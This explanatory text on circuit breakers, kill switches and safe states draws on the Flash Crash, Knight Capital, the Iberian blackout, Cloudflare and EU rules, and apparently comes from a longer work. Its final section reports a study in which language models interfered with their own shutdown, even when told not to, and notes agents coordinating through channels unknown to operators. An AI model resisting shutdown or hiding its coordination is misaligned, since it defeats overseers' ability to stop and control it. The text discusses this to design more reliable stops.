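Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the late 1980s. The best-known test of a circuit breaker was a five-second trading pause during the Flash Crash of May 2010. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the crash that September. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's executive summary.

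At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

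High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They usually don't hold many contracts for long, and they soon began to sell. The rising volume made the mutual fund's program sell faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9 percent rule, that volume would call for selling another 2,400 contracts. The program used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but almost nobody was buying contracts to hold.

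By then the orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level, and the price had fallen more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard triggers when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far, which for the E-Mini meant six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading then resumed with an auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

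That sequence suggests the pause worked, since buyers returned while the selling continued. But it is only one case, and nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

A second crisis hit individual stocks at about the same time, and circuit breakers helped cause it. Many trading firms had set their own systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check for bad data or excessive losses. This was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, few buyers were left. For some orders to sell at any price, the only remaining bids were placeholders of a cent. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

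### Rival explanations of the crash

Kirilenko and colleagues, whose preliminary analysis informed the official report, found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual pattern of trading as prices fell. The combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the 75,000 for sale. On this account, the fast traders didn't start the crash, but they had little capacity to absorb such a large sale.

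Other researchers have looked for weaknesses that existed before the sale began, and Golub and colleagues summarize two of their theories. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued that trading had become increasingly one-sided in ways that put market makers at risk of losses. Cespa and Foucault described a feedback loop in which traders who can't learn much from prices trade less, which makes prices even less informative.

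Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, suggests that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. Without arbitrageurs, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the stocks whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. The timing supports the theory, but a shortage of buyers could also have caused both the divergence and the crash.

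The US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined detailed trading data and concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Like the regulators, they blamed a large sale, carried out badly in a nervous market.

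These explanations are largely compatible, since a badly designed selling program would do the most damage in a market with few buyers and failing arbitrage. The breaker could work whatever had driven buyers away, because it responded to a price that was moving too far and gave them time to return.

### Current halts and price bands

In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual stocks, and in May 2012 it approved the price bands that replaced them, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The earlier breakers paused trading in a stock after its price had jumped, whereas the newer system blocks trades outside a band centred on the stock's average price over the past five minutes.

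| Rule | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Down 13% | 15-minute halt if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Down 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Band for large companies' stocks above $3 | 5% either way | No trades outside the band; five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
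| Band for other stocks above $3 | 10% either way | As above |
| Band for stocks from $0.75 to $3 | 20% either way | As above |
| Band for stocks under $0.75 | $0.15 or 75%, whichever is less | As above |

For most of these stocks, the bands double in width during the last 25 minutes of the day.

The market-wide thresholds are percentages because fixed numbers go out of date. In October 1997 the rules halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 350 points, and again at 550. The index had risen so far that 350 points was only about 4.5 percent. On 27 October the market reached the first threshold, reopened after half an hour and reached the second within 25 minutes. The payment service's refund limit would go out of date too if its traffic doubled.

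On 24 August 2015, stocks opened sharply lower and the price bands triggered 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, by SEC staff's count. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of stocks. Arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its stocks, but that morning many of the stocks had not opened or had halted, so nobody could reliably value the funds. Some funds fell several times as far as the stocks they held. Some halts also interrupted trading while prices were recovering. The exchanges later agreed that a halted stock should resume trading only after an auction on its main exchange.

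The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of the exchanges and several large financial firms, concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group had no similar days without halts for comparison, and its members were judging rules that they ran or traded under. Prices also fell further after some of the halts. On 16 March the index crossed the 7 percent threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had finished their opening auctions, and ended the day down 12 percent. But on none of the four days did the index reach the 13 percent threshold that would have triggered a second halt.

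### The magnet effect

If the market is down 6 percent and trading will halt at 7, a trader who must sell today may rush to sell before the halt. When many traders do this, their selling pushes the price toward the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described the mechanism in 1994.

From 1 January 2016, China's stock markets halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5 percent and closed for the day if it moved by 7 percent. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the market fell 5 percent within 15 minutes, and its loss reached 7 percent about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said that a magnet effect had made matters worse.

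Reaching the second threshold would not by itself prove a magnet effect, because the two thresholds were so close together. Suppose prices drift at random and typically move 3 percent over the rest of the day. A market already down 5 percent then has an even chance of falling another two points without any magnet effect. The chance of falling the six points between the American thresholds would be under 5 percent. The speed of the fall on 7 January is better evidence, because at the same rate of drift a typical two-minute movement is only about 0.3 percent. Traders were probably rushing to sell before the market closed, though they had also had 15 minutes to become more worried.

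Research on other markets gives mixed results. In 2003 David Cho and colleagues found that stock prices in Taiwan, which then had a daily price limit of 7 percent, rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a market-wide breaker lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the threshold and raises the chance of reaching it. In 2019 Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses in individual Nasdaq stocks helped traders work out what a stock was worth, but that afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

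The magnet effect is difficult to measure because whatever moved a price close to its limit may keep moving it. The evidence is strong enough to justify not setting thresholds close together or near ordinary daily movements, but not to justify giving up halts. Most software doesn't have this problem because honest customers don't know or care how close a breaker is to tripping, but attackers might. A thief who knew that the payment service approves all small payments when its fraud check is overloaded would have a reason to overload the check.

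### Forced sales in October 2025

Cryptocurrency markets have no halt that covers every exchange, but they have automatic protection for each account. A trader who deposits $10,000 can hold a position worth $100,000, and a 10 percent fall in price would wipe out the deposit. The exchange's software sells the position before the price falls that far so that the exchange doesn't take a loss. These forced sales push the price down, which triggers more forced sales.

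On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Over the next 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data company CoinGlass. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth and some smaller currencies by more than half. CoinGlass thought the true total was probably higher, because some exchanges report only part of their forced sales.

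Bad measurements made the problem worse. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance while trading much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own prices to value the tokens customers had put up as security, so it closed positions that would have stayed open at other exchanges' prices. It later paid about $283 million in compensation. Some exchanges also ran short of buyers and forcibly closed profitable positions held by traders who had bet on a fall.

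A halt on one exchange would not have solved this, because traders there could not have sold or added to their deposits while prices kept falling elsewhere, and the exchange would have reopened with larger losses to cover. A coordinated halt might have given buyers time to return, as in 2010, but dozens of exchanges in different countries would have had to agree to it.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

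Power stations disconnect from the grid when the voltage gets too high, which can damage equipment. On 28 April 2025 these protective disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

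The voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that produced less electricity also did less to hold the voltage down. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* notes that these plants could have controlled the voltage actively, but that nobody required them to.

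Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes the panel's 472-page report. Around midday, operators damped two episodes of oscillation in the grid by cutting exports and reconnecting power lines, which had the side effect of raising the voltage. From 12:32 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage rose further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides, times the main disconnections that followed:

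| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. Digital Substation puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the Granada disconnection.

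Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, above the usual European limit of 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, which left very little margin. Some generators tripped below the required voltage, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the rules. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected in large numbers, and grid operators could neither see nor control them.

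Spain's operators could also have lowered the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. About 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff switched the reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest.

When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and automatic equipment cuts off some customers to restore the balance. This last defence worked as designed but didn't stop the cascade, because cutting off customers does not lower a high voltage and tends to raise it by leaving lines more lightly loaded. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

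An extract from the full report, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), shows how a failure can be too fast to trigger an alarm. Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, but the European incident classification scale counts such a violation only after 30 seconds.

### Making many breakers work together

The trading firms, cryptocurrency exchanges and power stations all used breakers that protected their owners, and in each case one trip made the next more likely. An engineer should therefore work out how each trip affects the quantity that the other breakers measure. When one of the payment service's servers stops contacting the overloaded database, the load on the database falls and the other breakers become less likely to open, but when a health checker removes a server, the load on the remaining servers rises and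 they become more likely to fail.

If trips do make each other more likely, spreading out the thresholds can stop the cascade. Suppose 100 generators each raise the voltage by 0.1 kilovolts when they disconnect, and their thresholds are spread evenly over 5 kilovolts, or 20 per kilovolt. Each trip then pushes the voltage past 0.1 × 20 = 2 more thresholds, so *R*, the number of further failures that each failure causes, is 2, and the cascade can continue until every generator has disconnected. If the thresholds are spread over 20 kilovolts instead, *R* is 0.5, and when a disturbance directly trips five generators, about ten trip in all.

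Engineers can spread the thresholds only so far, since equipment set to trip at a higher voltage may be damaged. Reducing the effect of each trip is often better. The panel wants generators to absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, to counteract a disturbance before anything disconnects. It also wants grid operators to check protection settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, which could reveal a bad setting before it contributes to a blackout.

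Breakers in connected systems need compatible rules. Before three of the four halts in March 2020, S&P 500 futures had already hit their overnight limit of 5 percent, below the 7 percent threshold for stocks. The futures exchange has since widened its limit to 7 percent. It also reopens these futures five minutes before stocks after a market-wide halt, so that stock traders have a recent price.

Restarting needs as much planning as stopping. If all 100 of the payment service's breakers close at the same moment, the database's load jumps from 100 requests a second to 10,000, and the breakers may all open again. Each breaker should wait a slightly different time and then restore traffic in steps. AWS took almost two and a half hours to relax its last limits on starting servers in October 2025. In Spain, several attempts to restart regional grids independently failed, and operators had to reconnect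 those regions from neighbouring ones. Parts of the country had no power for up to 16 hours. The panel recommends compulsory restart tests every three years and clear rules for reconnecting solar panels, because those that reconnect too early can bring down a partly restored grid.

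## Building a kill switch and choosing a safe state

A circuit breaker limits one measured activity and usually resets itself. A kill switch is a manual or automatic control that immediately stops a function or a whole system and keeps it stopped until someone decides to restart it. Knight Capital, whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in US-listed shares, had no kill switch on its order router when the router went out of control on 1 August 2012.

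### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To fill each customer's order, called a parent order, Knight's router sent smaller child orders to the exchanges. Power Peg also sent child orders, and a counter stopped it once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which was left with nothing to stop it.

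In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check. The staged release probably couldn't have exposed the mistake, because the programme that used the flag didn't open until 1 August.

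At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending emails to staff that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over four million trades, an average of about 19,000 per order.

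Staff tried to find and fix the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they rolled back the seven servers that had the new code, which is normally a good response to trouble after a release. Those seven healthy servers then began running Power Peg too, because the previous version contained the fault and incoming orders still carried the flag.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for every second the router ran. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty.

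### A monitor that could only watch

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an internal account when the market opened, so almost all of the 45-minute delay came from the diagnosis and intervention terms in the monitoring delay formula.

The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of others, a total of $6.65 billion. That is an average of $2.5 million a second. If all the trades went through this account, it would have passed its limit in about a second at that pace, and in less than ten seconds at a tenth of it.

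Passing the limit had no effect because Knight's main risk monitor only displayed positions after trades had taken place and wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. During heavy trading it fell behind and reported wrong figures. Better figures would have helped staff understand the problem, but they would still have needed a way to stop the router.

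Another of Knight's trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build an automatic stop.

The SEC thought the router should also have had a check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the check refuses the next child order. It would have blocked the first surplus order even if nobody knew what Power Peg was. A kill switch is for faults that get past such checks. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, likewise recommends local checks before each trade as the primary tools.

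### What a kill switch needs

A kill switch has to work when the system it controls has failed, so it should depend on that system as little as possible. Knight's staff tried to correct the router by changing its software. Cutting the router's connection to the exchanges would have stopped new orders whatever the software was doing. An exchange can also cut the connection. FIA's *Best Practices for Exchange Risk Controls* lists kill switches that can be operated by the trader, the broker or the exchange. It also lists "cancel on disconnect", under which the exchange cancels a firm's waiting orders if the connection drops.

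The same idea can make a stop more reliable within one system. Suppose the payment service sends a stop message to its 100 servers, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of receiving and obeying it. The chance that all of them stop is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and one server that keeps running can do a lot of damage, as Knight's did. The service could instead give each server a permit that expires after two seconds unless a separate program renews it. To stop the service, the operator stops the renewals. A server that loses contact also stops within two seconds, though the whole service can make up to 20,000 decisions in that time. If the renewal program breaks down, a healthy service stops, so the operator needs a spare renewal program.

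Someone must also have clear authority to use the switch. Knight had no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss per second if it is, *D* the number of seconds the fault would otherwise continue, and *C* the cost of a stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose operators suspect that the payment service is sending out 10,000 false refunds, worth $500,000, every second. A full stop and restart takes ten minutes and, on the earlier figures, costs shops $15 million. If the fault is certain, stopping costs less than letting it run when the fault would otherwise last more than 30 seconds. If the chance of a real fault is one in ten, stopping has the lower expected cost when the fault would last more than five minutes. Few people would stop a payment network on a one in ten chance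 unless a written rule required it and protected them if they turned out to be wrong.

A shutdown is much less disruptive if the operator can stop refunds alone, but the operator must then know exactly what each switch stops. Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions in the account came from, because the account held trades from several sources. European rules address this by requiring a trading firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order it has sent.

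When losses build up this fast, the switch also needs an automatic trigger, because a person who takes one minute to decide lets through $30 million of false refunds. The trigger can use the same kinds of threshold as a circuit breaker, but the staff whose activity it limits shouldn't be able to switch it off. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, says traders should not be able to override a "hard block" themselves or get round it by splitting a blocked order.

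Finally, the operator has to use the switch regularly, since code that rarely runs is likely to contain faults that nobody has found.

### The kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare's rules system has a kill switch that disables a rule that is causing problems across the company's whole network within seconds. Staff had used it in several earlier incidents and had a written procedure, which they followed on 5 December 2025.

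Cloudflare explains that its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from the flaw in React. The change increased the amount of each web request that the firewall could examine from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, and nobody needed the tool at that moment, so the engineers used the kill switch to turn off its test rules.

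Every rule has an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The rule that ran the tests had the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. Nobody had applied the switch to a rule of that type before. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but a later line of code tried to read the result that every "execute" rule was supposed to produce, and raised an error because there was none. That defect had been in the program for many years. Websites that used both the older version of Cloudflare's proxy and its standard set of firewall rules returned error pages for about 25 minutes. These sites accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic the company handled.

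Staff had the authority to use the switch and a procedure to follow, but the switch was not independent of the rules system. It couldn't be fully independent, because it was supposed to remove one rule while the program kept running with the rest, and the program had to handle the missing rule. A switch that cuts all power or all network connections avoids this problem. A partial switch is more useful because it lets the rest of the system keep running, but it needs more testing.

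Regular use had not been enough either, because it had never included this type of rule. Applying the switch once to each of the four types of action mentioned here, and sending a request through the old proxy each time, would probably have exposed the defect.

Turning off an idle tool was also not urgent. Cloudflare could have given its switch a gradual mode for routine jobs and an immediate mode for emergencies. Routine use would test the switch on a few servers at a time. If the first stage had covered 1 percent of traffic, the defect would have affected about 0.28 percent of all traffic.

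Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post by an engineer who strongly favours kill switches, points out that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new kinds of failure. But Cloudflare's kill switch had also helped to end earlier incidents, so the outage is a stronger reason to test kill switches than to do without them.

### When stopping is not safe

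A safe state is a condition an operator can put a system in and leave it in without causing further harm. Some systems are not in a safe state when they are switched off.

When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held the unwanted positions. It would have lost another $66.5 million if the shares it had bought had then fallen by 1 percent and those it had sold had risen by 1 percent. A switch that cancels every order can even increase a firm's risk, because some of those orders may be there to sell shares it holds if the price drops. A trading firm therefore needs a plan for reducing its positions after the stop, and staff or software that can still make the trades.

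A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. If it stops in its lane, other cars may hit it, or it may block an ambulance, as one of Waymo's stalled robotaxis did. The roadside is safer, but the car can't get there unless it can still steer and sense the road, and it loses both abilities if the stop immediately cuts off the driving software.

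An aircraft can't pull over to the roadside as a car can. If a kill switch cut the motors of a small drone hovering at 100 metres, the drone would hit the ground about four and a half seconds later. The safe state for an aircraft is a controlled landing, so the switch should hand control to a simpler program that can land it, as in the Simplex design.

Software can be in an unsafe state even after it has stopped. Suppose a program transfers $100 by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another. If a kill switch acts between the two steps, the money disappears. A payment service that handles 10,000 payments a second, each taking up to 50 milliseconds, could have 500 in progress when someone stops it. The operator can have it refuse new payments and finish those 500, which takes at most another 50 milliseconds. But if the fault is in the step that completes payments, finishing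 them does more harm, so the service has to stop at once. Databases handle this case by recording each intended change before making it. After a restart, the program reads the record and completes or reverses whatever is half done.

### Partial stops and reduced modes

Most faults affect only part of a system, so an operator should be able to choose among several stops, perhaps four for the payment service.

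| Stop | What continues | Suitable fault | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all refunds | Payments | Runaway refunds | Customers wait for their money |
| Refuse one bank's requests | Payments from other banks | A flood of requests from that bank | The bank must use its own fallback |
| Replace the fraud model with the simple $100 rule | Small payments at familiar shops | Wrong fraud scores | Some fraud, and many refusals |
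| Stop everything | Nothing | Corrupt account records, or an unknown fault | Shops lose $25,000 of profit a second |

The third is a reduced mode, in which the system keeps providing a simpler service. It is useful only if it doesn't depend on the part that has failed. The simple rule checks whether the customer has used the shop before, so it won't work properly if the customer records are corrupt.

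Choosing a narrow stop requires some idea of the cause. When the cause is unknown, one option is to start with the narrowest stop and move to a wider one every ten seconds until the harmful activity ends. With four levels, the service reaches a full stop after 30 seconds. A fault that costs $500,000 a second would do $15 million of damage in that time, as much as a ten-minute shutdown. The gradual approach therefore suits faults that do damage more slowly. For faults this expensive, it is better to stop everything first and then reopen the parts that prove healthy.

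Restarting should require more approval than stopping, because bringing back the fault is worse than the delay from a mistaken stop. The operator could let any engineer on duty stop the service but require two people to agree before it resumes. The service must also stay stopped. Cloud control software replaces servers that appear to have failed, so it may restart the faulty program within minutes unless it checks whether the kill switch is on.

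Before reopening, staff need to know what the system did while it was faulty. Trading firms can compare their own records with a drop copy, which is a separate report of their trades. The FIA slides list this comparison among the checks to make after trading. The payment service could compare its approvals and refunds with the banks' records. It can then reopen to a small share of traffic, with the same checks as a new release.

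### What trading law requires

The US Market Access Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.15c3–5*, 2011) applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. It requires them to have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong or duplicated, but it doesn't mention a kill switch. A broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

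The SEC's enforcement case against Knight, its first under the rule, suggests that the rule demands more than its wording says. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* (2013) says the SEC had issued no formal guidance, so it treats the order as a guide to what the regulator expected. Among the failings it lists is the lack of any control to halt a system when that system behaves abnormally.

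The rule, which required Knight to review its controls, had applied to the firm for about a year before the failure. Knight's staff had concluded that they complied, but their review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router went wrong. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks used test data to quote prices in the live market, and it responded with changes aimed at that particular problem.

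The rule is still in force, but some brokers break it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that set limits at unreasonable levels, leave some order types out of their checks, or rely on suppliers' controls without understanding them. It recommends regularly testing whether hard blocks work. Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026) reports that the SEC proposed amending the rule in June 2026 as part of a wider deregulation. The law firm describes the changes as conforming amendments, which update references to other rules that the SEC wants to abolish. The 2011 text contains such a reference only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges, so the main duties would probably stay the same.

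European law requires trading firms to have a kill switch. Under *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that the firm can combine switches and procedures instead of using one button or one piece of software, but a single decision must be able to withdraw all the orders or any part of them. It adds that the firm should use these switches and procedures gradually enough to avoid disrupting the market. Trading venues need a kill switch too. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the British regulator's copy of the European text, requires a venue to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so.

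Cancelling orders alone would not have stopped Knight's router, which kept sending new ones. European firms must therefore also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a trade without human approval. A briefing from ESMA (2026) adds that firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to catch the kind of loop that ruined Knight. It also says a firm should be able to suspend an algorithm supplied by another company without that company's consent, and that it is good practice to retest after changing the kill switch's logic. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding, but the rules it interprets are law.

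### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This goes further than the trading rules, which require firms to cancel orders but don't specify what condition the firm should be in afterwards. However, the article covers oversight by people, so it doesn't require the automatic trigger that a fast system also needs.

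As of December 2026, this requirement does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in employment or critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

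Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Machinery has moved to a separate law, under which the Commission must introduce equivalent requirements by August 2028.

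Two of the fastest kinds of system are largely outside the requirement. ESMA notes that AI used for trading does not currently count as high-risk, though the EU reviews the list every year. The payment service's fraud model probably would not count either, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Operators of these systems would need to build a stop control for their own reasons or because financial regulators require one.

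### Stopping large groups of AI agents

Little has been published about stopping large groups of AI agents, and most of the related evidence concerns one agent at a time. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models simple tasks and tested whether they would allow a shutdown before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when told not to. In some versions of the test, this happened in up to 97 percent of runs. The results don't show how often an agent would resist in ordinary use, because they varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, the tests were artificial, and developers have since replaced the models. They are still a good reason not to rely on an agent's cooperation to stop it.

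The switch should therefore act on things the agents need but cannot change, such as access to the model, the network and payment accounts. Expiring permits work well for this because an agent cannot act once its permit runs out, regardless of what it is trying to do.

Agents give people a little more time. If 1,000 agents each take a step every five seconds, together they take 200 steps a second. A stop that takes one minute would let through 12,000 steps, compared with 600,000 decisions by the payment service. But a single step may delete a database or send a large payment, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the harm.

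Deciding what the switch must stop is harder for agents than for a trading router, because agents may be working together through channels the operator doesn't know about, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The operator needs a current list of all running agents, their accounts and the jobs they have started, because a scheduled purchase can still go through after the agent that arranged it has stopped.

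Almost every agent will be partway through a task when the stop comes. If 1,000 agents are each changing a different customer's records, the stop could leave up to 1,000 half-finished changes. Pausing the agents between steps and saving their work makes these changes easier to sort out, but the agents cannot simply resume, because prices, files and other people's plans may have changed during the pause. An operator could rehearse the whole process with ten agents on copies of real data and measure the time from the stop order until the last action takes effect.
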